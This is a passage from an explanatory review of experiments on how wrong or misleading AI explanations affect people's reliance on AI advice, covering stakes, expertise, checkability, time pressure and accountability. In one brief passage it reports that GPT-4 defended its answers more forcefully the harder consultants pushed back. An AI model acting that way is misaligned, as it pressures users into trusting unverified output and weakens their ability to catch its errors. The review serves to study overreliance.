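|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy with the AI's help** | 60.8% (no help) | 87.9% | 92.5% | 86.0% |
| **Accuracy afterwards, alone** | 51.3% | 65.4% | 72.5% | 63.3% |
| **Score for describing the styles** | 57.2% | 62.4% | 60.0% | 54.6% |

In a study by Spitzer and colleagues, people who had read incorrect AI explanations scored 9.2 points lower on the final test than people who had read correct ones, or about half a photograph out of six. The evidence for this difference is weak (p = 0.085 in a one-sided test for harm). The same group scored only 2.1 points lower than people who had seen the AI's advice alone, which could easily be chance, and 12 points higher than people who had never had an AI. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that incorrect explanations impair people's later work and their reasoning, which is a stronger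 claim than these figures support.

That last result probably occurred because people could learn from the advice itself. Anyone who saw it looked at 12 correctly labelled buildings and could learn from them regardless of the explanation. Correct explanations may have helped people learn more, but wrong ones seem to have added nothing.

Accuracy also fell in every AI group once the help ended. It dropped by 22.7 points after incorrect explanations, 22.5 after advice alone and 20.0 after correct explanations. The group without AI dropped by 9.6 points, so the final photographs may have been harder. The fall after incorrect explanations, which Spitzer and colleagues describe as the most pronounced, was only 0.2 points larger than the fall after advice alone, so most of it came from no longer having the AI's correct answers.

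The descriptions of the styles give a somewhat clearer sign of damage. People who had read incorrect explanations scored 7.8 points lower than those who had seen only the advice (p = 0.046). Their gaps from people who had read correct explanations (5.4 points) and from those without AI (2.6 points) could be due to chance. Some participants may therefore have learned to recognise the buildings while picking up wrong ideas about what distinguishes them. Those ideas could lead to mistakes with an unusual building, where the labelled examples are less help.

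While the AI was available, incorrect explanations lowered accuracy by only 1.9 points compared with the advice alone, again a difference that could be due to chance. In the flower puzzle, by contrast, bad reasons for right answers were clearly associated with worse performance. The students could work on that puzzle themselves and reject an answer if the reason looked silly. Most people know too little about Georgian windows to do the same, so the participants accepted the correct label.

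Participants earned 4 pence for each correct answer, up to 96 pence on top of a £2.25 payment. While using the AI, they could open descriptions of the building styles at any point and check its reasons against them, but the small bonus gave them little incentive to. They were tested immediately afterwards, so the experiment can't show whether wrong ideas about the styles would fade within days or build up over months of using the same system at work.

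## Do higher stakes make people more careful with wrong AI advice?

Higher stakes made people a little more careful with wrong AI advice in some experiments and made no clear difference in others. In one small experiment, people with more at stake followed wrong advice more often. Most of these experiments gave people advice without explanations, so they provide only indirect evidence about misleading explanations.

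### When checking pays

People who could earn 4 pence for naming a building's style had little reason to check the AI's answer. People with more at stake should be more willing to check, and a short calculation shows when checking is worth the effort.

Let p be the chance that the advice is wrong, L the loss from following wrong advice, c the cost of checking, and d the chance that checking reveals an error. Someone who follows the advice without checking expects to lose p × L. Someone who checks pays c and still misses some errors, so their expected loss is c + p × (1 − d) × L. Checking is the better choice when the second amount is smaller than the first, which simplifies to this rule:

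*Check if p × d × L > c*

Suppose the advice is wrong one time in five, and checking takes time worth £2 and reveals half of the errors. Checking is worthwhile when the possible loss from an error is more than £20. If the user knows little about the subject and would find just one in 20 errors, the threshold rises to £200. These thresholds apply only if a user who finds an error can correct it, and checking never makes anyone reject good advice.

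The rule predicts that people will check more as L rises, but people can act only on their own estimates of p and d. If a persuasive explanation convinces a user that the advice is wrong only one time in 20, and the other numbers stay the same, checking seems worthwhile only above £80. A user with £50 at stake would then skip a check that was worth making. Other explanations can lower the threshold by making errors easier to find. L also has to matter to the person deciding, and a loan officer may care less about a borrower's loss than the borrower does.

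### Larger rewards in a maze

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) provides the clearest support for the prediction. Across five experiments, 731 people had to work out which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right about 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggestion, and others also saw the AI's path to that exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake.

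The researchers varied the size of the maze, the way they showed the path, and the reward.

| Change | Effect on how often people followed wrong suggestions |
|---|---|
| **Medium maze instead of a small one, no path shown** | Rose |
| **Highlighted path added, small or medium maze** | No clear change |
| **Highlighted path added, large maze** | Fell |
| **Path described in words instead of highlighted** | Rose |
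| **Path turns blue after crossing a wall, large maze** | Fell to 0%, among 15 people |
| **Reward per correct maze raised from $0.01 to $0.50, large maze** | Fell |

These results fit the rule well. Solving a large maze takes a lot of effort, and a highlighted path makes checking the AI's answer much quicker. A path written out as "left, up, right" takes so long to follow that people who had it did no better than those with no explanation. When people could choose between a full reward of 100 credits without an explanation and a smaller reward with one, they gave up about 19 more credits for a highlighted path than for a written one.

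The experiment on rewards involved 114 people, who each did half of their mazes for one cent per maze and half for 50 cents. Half of the participants saw highlighted paths throughout, which made the AI's errors easy to see. Both the larger reward and the highlighted path reduced overreliance, but the effect of the path was more than twice as large on the scale of the researchers' statistical model (2.47 against 0.93). A reward worth hundreds of dollars might have had a larger effect than the path.

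Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that high-stakes work may discourage people from relying on AI because a correct answer is worth so much. But they say they don't know whether their results extend to decisions such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. Their experiment rewarded people for each correct answer, whereas a serious mistake in those decisions brings a loss, and people don't weigh gains and losses equally.

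The maze explanations also differed from most misleading ones because people could see the error when a path went through a wall. The sentence about the asymmetrical mole, however, made a wrong diagnosis sound more convincing. A larger reward can lead someone to read that sentence more carefully, but they still won't learn from it that the mole is harmless.

### Paying people to resist wrong answers

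Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, varied only the payment and used much larger samples. They asked six questions about small details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. They chose details that an LLM was likely to get wrong, and the advice was wrong almost every time. The advice consisted of brief answers, not explanations designed to persuade.

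In three of their experiments, each with 812 to 853 people, half of the participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost for saying "I don't know". The other half were paid the same whatever they answered. Only some people in each half had access to the AI.

| Questions answered correctly | AI, nothing at stake | AI, money at stake | No AI, nothing at stake | No AI, money at stake |
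|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI on request** | 10% | 17% | 28% | 33% |
| **AI on request, reminders of the stakes** | 11% | 16% | 28% | 27% |
| **AI shown automatically, reminders of the stakes** | 7% | 14% | 27% | 27% |

Putting money at stake made people with the AI more accurate in all three experiments, by 5 to 7 points. In the experiments where people could choose whether to ask the AI, they asked it less often when money was at stake. In the one with reminders, they asked on an average of 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3. Because the AI's answers were the same with and without payment, people must have resisted them more often when paid. In the two experiments with reminders, money closed about a third of the accuracy gap between people with and without the AI.

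Most of the harm from wrong AI advice remained when the stakes were higher. In the experiment where people could ask the AI and saw reminders, those with money at stake answered "I don't know" to 8% of the questions, compared with 41% for people who had no AI. Under the payment rule, people with the AI would have lost an average of about 36 cents over the six questions, and people without it about 3 cents.

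The participants' confidence helps explain why the money didn't do more. Because a right answer earned as much as a wrong one lost, answering made sense for anyone who was more than 50% sure. In the experiment that asked about confidence, people with the AI and money at stake rated their confidence at 73.5 out of 100 on average. They had good reason to answer given what they believed, but their belief was mistaken. In terms of the checking rule, the payment raised L, but the AI's answers had already made p look small.

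Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that the AI would weaken the effect of money on people's willingness to say "I don't know", but they found no sign of this. They note that larger sums, or a risk to reputation, might have a stronger effect.

Another experiment found a larger improvement, but it combined a bonus with feedback. Shaw and Nave had 450 people solve puzzles with an AI assistant that was sometimes wrong, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. Half could earn a 20-cent bonus and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected 42% of the faulty advice, compared with 20% in the other half. The feedback may have mattered as much as the money, because it showed people that the AI made mistakes. Outside an experiment, users often don't learn of those mistakes for months, if ever. Shaw and Nave's paper,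 *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, reports that faulty advice still made people less accurate even with the bonus and feedback.

### The same reasoning with and without a bonus

The experiment that comes closest to testing stakes with mistaken explanations is in an appendix to *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind paper (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025). People recruited online judged whether sentences written by Gemini, Google's LLM, were accurate. An AI system searched the web for evidence, explained whether each claim in the sentence was true, and gave a verdict. The experiment used 280 sentences on which the AI was unsure. Its verdicts were right for only 60.5% of them, so participants saw plenty of mistaken reasoning.

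Some participants worked alone, some saw the search results and quoted evidence, and some also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts. The researchers ran each version with and without a bonus. The bonus doubled hourly pay for participants who rated at least six sentences and got at least 80% right.

The bonus didn't significantly change overall accuracy in any version. But on the sentences that the AI got wrong, people working alone were right 61.4% of the time without the bonus and 67.1% with it, a barely statistically significant difference. People who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did much worse on these sentences. The paper's coefficients imply that they got roughly 40% right with or without the bonus. The bonus may have made people work harder on difficult sentences, but only when the AI hadn't already given them an answer with reasons.

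This result is the best available evidence that a reward doesn't protect people from mistaken explanations, but it has several weaknesses:

- The reasoning always came with a verdict, so the experiment can't show whether people would have ignored the bonus if they had seen the verdict alone.
- Different people took part with and without the bonus, and the versions with both AI help and a bonus ran a week after the rest.
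- Average accuracy was around 70%, so many participants may have thought that the 80% target was out of reach and stopped trying for it.

With or without the bonus, people who saw only the search results and quotes, with no conclusion to accept, did about as well on these sentences as people working alone.

### A deadly disease in invented creatures

Johnson used a story as well as money to make the stakes feel higher, and found that people followed wrong advice more often when they did. Participants diagnosed "Blockies", computer-generated creatures made of eight blocks. A Blocky had an invented bone disease if its "X-ray" showed at least two of the listed symptoms. After a tutorial and some practice, participants judged 40 X-rays alone, then judged them again in a different order with an AI's advice. The AI gave diagnoses without explanations and was right about 28 of the 40.

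| | Low stakes | Raised stakes |
|---|---|---|
| **Participants analysed** | 24 | 28 |
| **Promised bonus** | £1.50 | £4.50 |
| **Accuracy needed to keep all of it** | 75% | 90% |
| **The disease** | Mild, with low-risk treatment | Life-threatening, with invasive treatment |
| **Warning on the screen** | No | Yes |

Johnson expected the raised-stakes group to take longer, trust the AI less, follow less wrong advice and make more accurate diagnoses. The group did take longer when it had the AI's help, but it followed more wrong advice and was no more accurate. Trust in the AI was the same in both groups, with a median of 3.38 out of 5.

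Deferring more to the AI was a poor way to protect the bonus. Someone who accepted every AI diagnosis would have been right 70% of the time. In the raised-stakes group, the bonus shrank as accuracy fell from 90% to 75%, so that person would apparently have lost all of it. In the low-stakes group, they would have kept about £1 of the £1.50.

Johnson also looked at whether taking longer helped people keep a correct first diagnosis when the AI disagreed. In the low-stakes group, the odds of keeping the right answer were about three times as high for each standard deviation of extra time. The paper concludes that at raised stakes, people deferred more to wrong advice the longer they thought. But its coefficients suggest that longer thought neither helped nor hurt at raised stakes, because the estimated effect of raised stakes almost exactly cancels the benefit of extra time.

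The extra time may not have helped much because the symptoms were hard to judge. Johnson suggests that people who couldn't confirm their own diagnosis may have deferred to the AI under pressure, perhaps to share responsibility for the result. The checking rule predicts that higher stakes will make little difference when checking rarely reveals an error, but it doesn't predict that people will follow more wrong advice. If the finding is real, something besides the expected effort of checking must have contributed to it.

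The finding may not be real, because the evidence for it is borderline. With 52 people, an effect of the reported size (r = 0.27) is almost exactly at the usual threshold for statistical significance. A related measure, how often people kept a right answer after seeing wrong advice, fell from 0.42 to 0.33, but the drop narrowly missed that threshold. The difference in decision time is also uncertain, since a gap of 0.44 standard deviations between groups this small would not normally be significant.

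It is also unclear how much the stakes differed in participants' minds. Both groups gave the task a median importance of 5 out of 5. The low-stakes group may have cared as much as the high-stakes group, or the scale may have hidden a difference because almost everyone chose the highest rating.

The frightening story could also have made people quicker to call a creature sick, with or without the AI. The groups did not differ significantly when they judged the same X-rays without the AI, which counts against this explanation. But a modest difference could easily have gone undetected in a sample this small.

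### When a mistake looks serious

People may also become more careful after they see an AI make a serious mistake. *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025) asked 364 people to imagine they were either military operators looking for threats or social media moderators protecting teenagers from harmful images. An AI labelled 14 images, and participants said whether they agreed with each label before seeing the correct one.

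Most participants saw the AI make one mistake, flagging a harmless image as dangerous, while others saw none. The mistake was either severe or minor, according to ratings from a separate group, and it came first, last or at a random point. At the end, everyone rated their trust in the AI from 1 to 5.

| When the mistake came | Trust after a severe mistake | Trust after a minor mistake |
|---|---|---|
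| **First image** | 2.98 | 3.24 |
| **Random point** | 3.05 | 3.27 |
| **Last image** | 2.72 | 3.30 |

Participants who saw no mistake gave average ratings of 3.40 and 3.26 in the two corresponding groups. A minor mistake therefore barely lowered trust, while a severe one at the end lowered it by more than half a point. After an early severe mistake, trust could partly recover if the AI got the remaining images right. One participant wrote that the AI "'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one."

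The AI made one mistake in 14 images in all six groups in the table, so severe mistakes gave people no more reason than less severe ones to think it was often wrong. But they did show how much harm a mistake could do, which is a good reason to be more careful under the checking rule. The effect of timing is harder to justify, since a serious mistake is just as informative when it comes first.

Freel and colleagues' statistical model showed no significant difference between the military and social media settings, either in overall trust or in how the severity and timing of mistakes affected it. This result doesn't support their conclusion that people are more sensitive to these mistakes when the stakes are high. They drew that conclusion because only the military groups showed significant drops in trust. Compared with no mistake, a severe final mistake lowered trust by 0.85 points in the military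 setting and 0.55 in the social media setting. With only about 23 people in each group, the social media drop was not significant, but that doesn't show that the mistake mattered less there.

The study measured trust, not reliance, and the AI gave no explanations. Participants also learned of every mistake. A misleading explanation can keep users from discovering that the AI was wrong, and then even a very serious error won't lower their trust.

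### Avoiding the algorithm altogether

One way to be careful is to refuse an AI's help. In *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity* (Filiz, Judek and colleagues, 2023), 143 German students imagined running a business and chose whether an algorithm or a human expert should carry out a service. They knew the algorithm would succeed 70% of the time and the human 60%. Each student considered one service and earned €4 if it succeeded, so choosing the human lowered a student's expected earnings by 40 cents.

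| Service | Share who chose the human expert |
|---|---|
| **Assessing criminal case files** | 54.5% |
| **Driving passengers** | 48.0% |
| **Reading MRI scans** | 45.8% |
| **Choosing recipes** | 39.1% |
| **Matching people for dates** | 25.0% |
| **Forecasting the weather** | 24.0% |

Overall, 49.3% of participants chose the less reliable human for the three services where a failure could be serious, compared with 29.2% for the other three. Filiz and colleagues had expected higher stakes to make people pay more attention to the success rates. They call the opposite result a tragedy because people rejected the better option most often where a failure would do the most harm.

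The consequences were imaginary, and the money at stake was the same for everyone. The services also differed in ways other than how serious their consequences were. For example, some students may have felt that a person should judge a criminal case, whatever the success rates. Earlier studies also had mixed results. Filiz and colleagues describe one by Castelo, Bos and Lehmann in which distrust of algorithms varied with the type of task, and one by Renier, Schmid Mast and Bekbergenova in which the size of the consequences made no difference.

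This result seems to conflict with Johnson's, possibly because the participants had different options. The students chose between an algorithm and a human expert before either had given any advice. Johnson's participants had no other adviser and could already see the AI's diagnosis. A person might well prefer a human doctor for a serious illness but still defer to an AI when no doctor is available.

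Avoiding an AI protects people from its misleading explanations but also deprives them of its good advice, so it reduces overreliance but increases underreliance. When people choose whether to use the AI before seeing its advice, that choice also can't show whether they have become better at telling right advice from wrong.

### The missing experiment

The ideal experiment would give everyone the same task and randomly assign them to four groups, with low or high stakes and with or without the same misleading explanation. Each group would receive both right and wrong advice. Researchers could then tell whether higher stakes protect people from the explanation or just make them more suspicious of the advice.

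No published experiment appears to have isolated the effect of misleading AI explanations at both high and low stakes. Jain and colleagues came closest, but they didn't separate the AI's reasoning from its verdict. Vasconcelos and colleagues varied both the reward and the explanation, but their explanations exposed the AI's mistakes. The experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues and by Johnson had no designed explanations.

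Researchers could test the effect of higher stakes by adapting the experiment on medical students choosing drugs. Every student could see the same cases, advice and AI explanations, but the donation to patients for an accurate answer would be, say, 50 times as large for half of them. The students' knowledge would stay the same, and a patient would benefit from the extra care.

The experiment would be difficult to run because it would have to be large. In the studies that compared wrong advice with and without an explanation, the explanation usually added only a few percentage points of harm, so any change in that harm would also be small. If higher stakes reduced it by five points, researchers would need roughly 3,100 separate judgments of wrong advice in each of the four groups to have a good chance of detecting the change. If each medical student judged about four pieces of wrong advice,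 the experiment would need more than 3,000 students. Online experiments can recruit that many people, but usually pay them too little to make a mistake costly.

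## What else differs between a clinic and an office?

Mistaken explanations seemed to do more harm to people judging moles than to people judging used cars. When the AI was wrong about a mole, adding LLM text to its diagnosis lowered lay people's accuracy by a further 6.5 points. When it was wrong about a car's price, adding an explanation lowered the rate at which people rejected its verdict by only 2.3 points. This gap can't safely be attributed to cancer being more serious than overpaying for a car, because the real stakes were close to zero in both experiments. The people judging cars also had some experience of buying them, and their AI was wrong more often. When the same people rated wrong exam answers from both fields, they trusted them almost equally.

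Besides stakes, a clinic and an office could differ in at least five ways: how easily people can check the AI's advice, how much they know, how much time they have, whom they answer to, and how often the AI is wrong.

### Answers that users can hardly check

An accountant who doubts a total can add up the column again, but a doctor often can't find out on the spot whether a diagnosis is right. Sadeghi, Pöttgen and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining the Unexplainable*, argue that explanations influence people most when people can't judge the answer for themselves. How hard an answer is to check is different from how hard it is to find. A maze can be hard to solve, but a suggested route is easy to check, while a beginner at chess can't find the best move or recognise it when someone suggests it.

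The experiment used three tasks with answers that are hard to check. The 162 participants read short lists of facts and judged whether a person had a high risk of stroke, whether it would rain the next day at a place in Australia, or whether water was safe to drink. Each participant did two of the three tasks, with four cases in each. For each case, they answered, saw a prediction from a system called SAL3, and could then change their answer. SAL3 made its predictions at random, and the researchers chose cases so that it was right half the time.

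Some participants saw only the prediction, while the others also saw a reason that a simple program had assembled from real data. One reason given for predicting a low risk of stroke was that 86.36% of people with similar values for "the most influential features" were also at low risk. The figure was real, but SAL3 had used none of those features.

In the 473 cases where participants first disagreed with SAL3, seeing reasons roughly doubled the odds that they would switch to its answer (odds ratio 2.18, confidence interval 1.04 to 4.56). A typical participant would switch about 56% of the time with reasons and 37% without. Although SAL3's answers were only guesses, people who saw reasons were also more confident in their final answers and said they trusted SAL3 more.

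All three tasks were hard to check, so the experiment can't show that the reasons would have had less effect on a task that was easier to check. The analysis also combined the tasks, so it doesn't compare stroke with rain, where mistakes have very different consequences. The maze experiments are better evidence on checkability, because a highlighted path made errors quick to find and reduced overreliance in large mazes.

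People don't always check an AI's advice, even when checking is easy. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, participants classified samples by their mix of dark and light cells. People working alone misclassified 4% of the samples that were 60% dark. A simulated AI gave wrong recommendations for those samples, and people who had its help misclassified 32% to 35% of them, though they could have caught the errors just by looking. This is evidence about wrong advice, not about explanations.

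Office workers may try to check a chatbot's answer by questioning the chatbot. Walsh, writing for MIT Sloan, describes a study of 72 consultants at Boston Consulting Group who tried to validate GPT-4's output. The harder they pushed back, the more forceful its defenses of its answers became. Checking this way produces more explanations, but not necessarily any independent evidence.

### The same support in two kinds of puzzle

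An explanation can have very different effects in two tasks with the same stakes. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) paid university students 10 shekels for each correct answer on either of two tasks. One group solved visual puzzles, choosing which of eight panels completed a pattern. Another answered verbal reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Each student did ten problems, and the AI was wrong on four of them.

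The researchers divided the students into groups of 20 that saw different kinds of support. In this table, correcting an error means rejecting the AI's wrong answer and choosing the right one.

| | LLM explanation | AI's probability for each answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Visual puzzles: right answers followed** | 84.2% | 75.8% |
| **Visual puzzles: errors corrected** | 16.2% | 37.5% |
| **LSAT questions: right answers followed** | 89.2% | 55.0% |
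| **LSAT questions: errors corrected** | 47.5% | 35.0% |

Students with LLM explanations corrected the fewest errors in the visual puzzles and the most in the LSAT questions, a difference of 31 points, although the pay and the AI's error rate were the same for both tasks. A gap between medical and business experiments could therefore arise without any difference in stakes.

The result for the visual puzzles is uncertain. The percentages represent 13 and 30 corrected errors out of 80, and the differences among the four kinds of support were not statistically significant (p = .055). The two groups also used different AI systems, so they may have seen different mistakes. In an earlier abstract, Cohen and colleagues attributed the contrast between the tasks to "cognitive modality", roughly whether people reason in pictures or words. In the current version, they treat this as one of several possibilities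 and no longer claim a "persuasion paradox".

The evidence of a benefit looks stronger for the LSAT questions. Students who read LLM explanations got 72.5% right, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only the AI's answer. The evidence that they corrected more errors is less clear because the paper reports the same test statistic for accuracy and error correction, which suggests a misprint.

Some of the contrast may arise because the LSAT explanations were easier to check. An LSAT question and its explanation are both in words, so a student can compare them, whereas a student solving a visual puzzle has to translate the explanation into shapes. The puzzles may also have been too hard for most students to correct the AI, since students working alone got only 24.6% right. And the LSAT explanations came from ChatGPT-5, a newer model than the one that explained the puzzles.

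In a smaller study, 27 master's students solved visual puzzles in stages. Their accuracy was 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer and 48.8% after they saw its explanation, but their average confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5.

### Expertise

The lay people and physicians in the skin study did different tasks, so comparing them can't show how much expertise protects people. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a better comparison by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated the same 50 mammograms. The AI was right about all of the first ten, which established its credibility, but wrong about 12 of the other 40.

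| Share of mammograms rated correctly | Normally | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Inexperienced** | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| **Moderately experienced** | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| **Very experienced** | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate to begin with, so experience seems to have affected how the radiologists handled wrong advice more than how well they read mammograms. The most experienced group's accuracy still fell by 37 points. The review doesn't mention any explanations, so these losses are best attributed to the wrong advice alone.

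*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* found a similar pattern when the advice included heat maps. When the AI was wrong, radiography students lost 9.6 points of accuracy, compared with 4.8 for all participants. When it was right, they gained about as much as everyone else. These figures combine the effects of the heat map and the AI's decision.

Written reasons might weaken the protection that expertise gives. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with online crowd workers on decisions about tutoring. When the AI gave a wrong label without a reason, the tutors were wrong 66.0% of the time and the crowd workers 75.5%. When the AI gave only written reasoning, the two groups did not differ significantly, though the tutors may still have had an advantage that the study was too small to detect. These error rates also include people who would have made the same mistake without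 the AI.

### People who enjoy thinking hard

Users also differ in how much they enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, reanalysed two experiments in which 146 people judged loan applications and 96 screened job candidates. An AI gave its answer and confidence level. Some participants then saw how the facts of that application influenced the answer, while others saw a more general account of how the model made decisions.

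When the AI was right, its stated confidence had the largest effect on whether participants also decided correctly. High confidence nearly tripled the odds that they did, while an explanation of the specific case raised those odds by about half.

When the AI was wrong and had low confidence, 28% of people who liked effortful thinking less copied its answer after seeing the general explanation, compared with 11% after seeing the specific one. Surprisingly, among people who liked effortful thinking more, the specific explanation increased copying from 17% to about 24%. Cau and Spano suggest that analytical people may engage more deeply with the reasons and end up rationalising the AI's mistake.

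This reversal is based on only 133 decisions (p = .041), and its size is unclear. The paper's regression implies changes in the same directions but much higher rates of copying in the hiring task, falling from 81% to 62% in the first group and rising from 67% to 80% in the second. Everyone in the analysis saw some explanation, so the analysis can't show whether either kind was better than none. If clinicians and office workers differ in this trait, the same explanation could affect them differently whatever the stakes.

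### Time pressure

Time pressure can make even experts rely more on an AI. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology staff, nearly all of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, the participants judged the same images again, this time with an AI's estimate and visual explanations, including a picture of the cells it had detected. In each round, half the images had a 10-second countdown.

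| With the AI's help | No countdown | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| **Right judgments that became wrong after wrong advice** | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| **Average size of those errors (percentage points)** | 19.4 | 27.8 |
| **Weight given to the AI (0 = ignored, 1 = adopted)** | 0.48 | 0.54 |

A judgment counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the proportion of tumour cells needed for one kind of DNA test. The countdown made people rely more on the AI, but it didn't make harmful changes more common. Errors also looked larger with the countdown, though each average comes from only 19 cases. More experienced staff relied on the AI less.

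The overall rate of harmful changes, about 7%, understates how easily wrong advice misled these experts, because it is a share of all their judgments, including those where the AI was right or they were already wrong. Everyone saw the explanations, so the study can't separate their effect from that of the AI's estimate. The countdown also imitates hospital work imperfectly, since the pressure there usually comes from the number of cases.

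*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* tested time pressure in a task with much lower stakes. It asked 302 people to judge hotel reviews with an AI that was right half the time. They saw either the AI's verdict alone, the verdict with highlighted words, or the verdict with reasons written by ChatGPT. Everyone worked under three sets of terms:

- a 50-cent bonus for each correct answer
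- the same bonus, but only for answers given within 30 seconds
- the same bonus, with an 80-cent penalty for each mistake

The time limit made people who read ChatGPT's reasons less likely to keep a correct first answer when the AI disagreed. People under the limit took about 20 seconds on average, which was less time than they had. One participant admitted to just going with the AI's decision in the timed cases.

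The penalty also seems to have made people defer to the AI slightly more, whether or not it gave reasons. When the advice was wrong, the share of correct first answers that people kept fell by about 8% with ChatGPT's reasons and 6% with no reasons. People spent 40% longer on their first answers and 10% longer considering the advice, but, as with Johnson's invented disease, the extra time didn't help them resist wrong advice.

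This design comes close to testing whether stakes change the effect of a misleading explanation, because it varied both the cost of a mistake and the reasons people saw. But 80 cents is a small loss, and the measure of resistance uses only about two reviews per person under each set of terms. The results are also hard to reconcile. Without a time limit or penalty, people who read ChatGPT's reasons resisted wrong advice better than people who saw none, but the paper's regression links explanations to weaker resistance.

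### Answering to someone else

A doctor may have to justify a mistake to a patient, a hospital or a court, while an analyst may have to justify one to a manager. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), cited by Marcoccia and colleagues, found that holding people accountable for accuracy made them less likely to follow wrong automated advice. No experiment completed in 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested this with an AI's explanations. An ongoing trial, *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, varies how accountable people are for an AI's errors when they forecast product demand, but it won't finish until December 2027.

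The closest recent evidence is about incentives. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) argues that the usual design of AI-assisted work gives people too little reason to think for themselves, and reports that changing their incentives significantly reduced overreliance. This evidence is indirect, because earning a bonus for correct answers is different from having to defend a mistake.

Accountability can also make decisions worse. In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla note that people who must answer to someone often work harder, but may also choose what they think that person would prefer. A doctor who expects questions about overriding an AI might find it safer to follow its advice and use its explanation as justification.

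*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found that trainee doctors in breast imaging behaved in a way that fits this concern. The trainees put each case into a standard diagnostic category and chose what to do next for the patient. In 19.4% of the cases they categorised correctly, they still changed the patient's management to follow a wrong AI estimate. In 4.3% of evaluations, they chose the wrong category but the right management.

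The paper suggests that the trainees delegated responsibility for the decision that would affect the patient. If so, the same people were easier to sway on the more consequential of their two decisions. However, a risk estimate bears more directly on what to do next than on how to categorise an image, and the standard categories may have been easier to check. The study didn't vary accountability, so its results can't distinguish between these explanations.

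### How often the AI is wrong

People can't adjust for an AI's error rate if they don't know it. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), participants read transcripts from a game show and tried to tell who was lying. With advice from a poor AI, they did worse than they would have done alone, partly because they expected too much of it, but they recovered once they learned how accurate it was. A good AI helped them whether or not they knew its accuracy.

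The error rate also affects whether explanations look helpful overall. In the mole study, adding LLM text to the diagnosis produced a net gain of 2.9 points. If people responded the same way to an AI that was right only half the time, the text would produce a net loss of about 0.9 points.

The experiments used AIs with very different error rates. The AI was right about 73% of the time for the drug choices in Khanna and colleagues' experiment, 75% for the German used cars, and about half the time when people judged whether cars were worth more or less than $15,000. Comparing overall accuracy in medicine and business therefore mixes the effect of the explanations with the effect of the error rates the researchers chose.

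### What the comparisons can isolate

The table classifies the main experiments by stakes, expertise and checkability. Stakes are "imagined" if they exist only in the scenario and a mistake would harm no real patient or customer. The last column shows which causes each experiment can separate from the others.

| Experiment | Stakes | Users | Can they check? | Cause it can isolate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
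| **Vasconcelos and colleagues: mazes** | 1 or 50 cents | Lay people | Easily, with a highlighted path | Stakes and checkability |
| ***How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*: hotel reviews** | Small bonus, with or without a penalty | Lay people | Hardly | Small stakes and time pressure |
| **Johnson: invented disease** | Imagined, mild or deadly, plus a bonus | Lay people | Hardly | Stakes, but not pay from story |
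| **Sadeghi and colleagues: stroke, rain and water** | Imagined, low to high | Mostly non-experts | Hardly | None |
| **Cohen and colleagues: puzzles and LSAT questions** | Small payment | Students | Depends on the task | None |
| **Xu and colleagues: moles** | Imagined, high | Lay people | Hardly | None |
| **Xu and colleagues: skin diseases** | Imagined, high | Physicians and medical students | Partly | Expertise |
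| **Khanna and colleagues: drugs** | Imagined, high, plus small payments | Medical students | Partly | None |
| **Rosbach and colleagues: tumour cells** | Imagined, high | Pathology staff | Partly, given time | Time pressure |
| **When Modalities (Dis)Agree: used cars** | Imagined, moderate | People with some experience | Partly | None |
| **Lane and colleagues: funding** | Real, for applicants | Experts and community screeners | Facts easily, judgments hardly | Expertise, and checkability in part |

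Most of these studies set out to measure the effect of an explanation, and several do that well, so "None" doesn't mean that an experiment failed. But two rows, such as moles and used cars, usually differ in several columns.

None of these experiments had specialists make a trivial decision in their own field, so the table can't show whether a pathologist would be easier or harder to mislead when little depended on the answer. None gave lay people an easily checked decision with grave consequences, and in none did clinicians face real consequences. Only the funding competition had serious real stakes, and they fell on the applicants.

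## What reduces the harm?

The designers of an AI system can change what users see and when they see it, or leave out the explanation, but they can't make a hospital diagnosis less serious. Nearly all the evidence on these remedies comes from AI systems that made unintended mistakes.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

"Cognitive forcing" means adding steps that make people think before they can accept an AI's answer. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the user sees the case and commits to an answer before seeing the AI's, which makes any disagreement hard to miss. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that cognitive forcing can reduce overreliance.

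Answering before seeing the AI's advice gives limited protection by itself. The medical students in Khanna and colleagues' experiment all rated the drugs before they saw the advice and predicted how much it would change their confidence, but mistaken explanations still misled them. Because every student did both, the experiment can't show whether they would otherwise have done worse.

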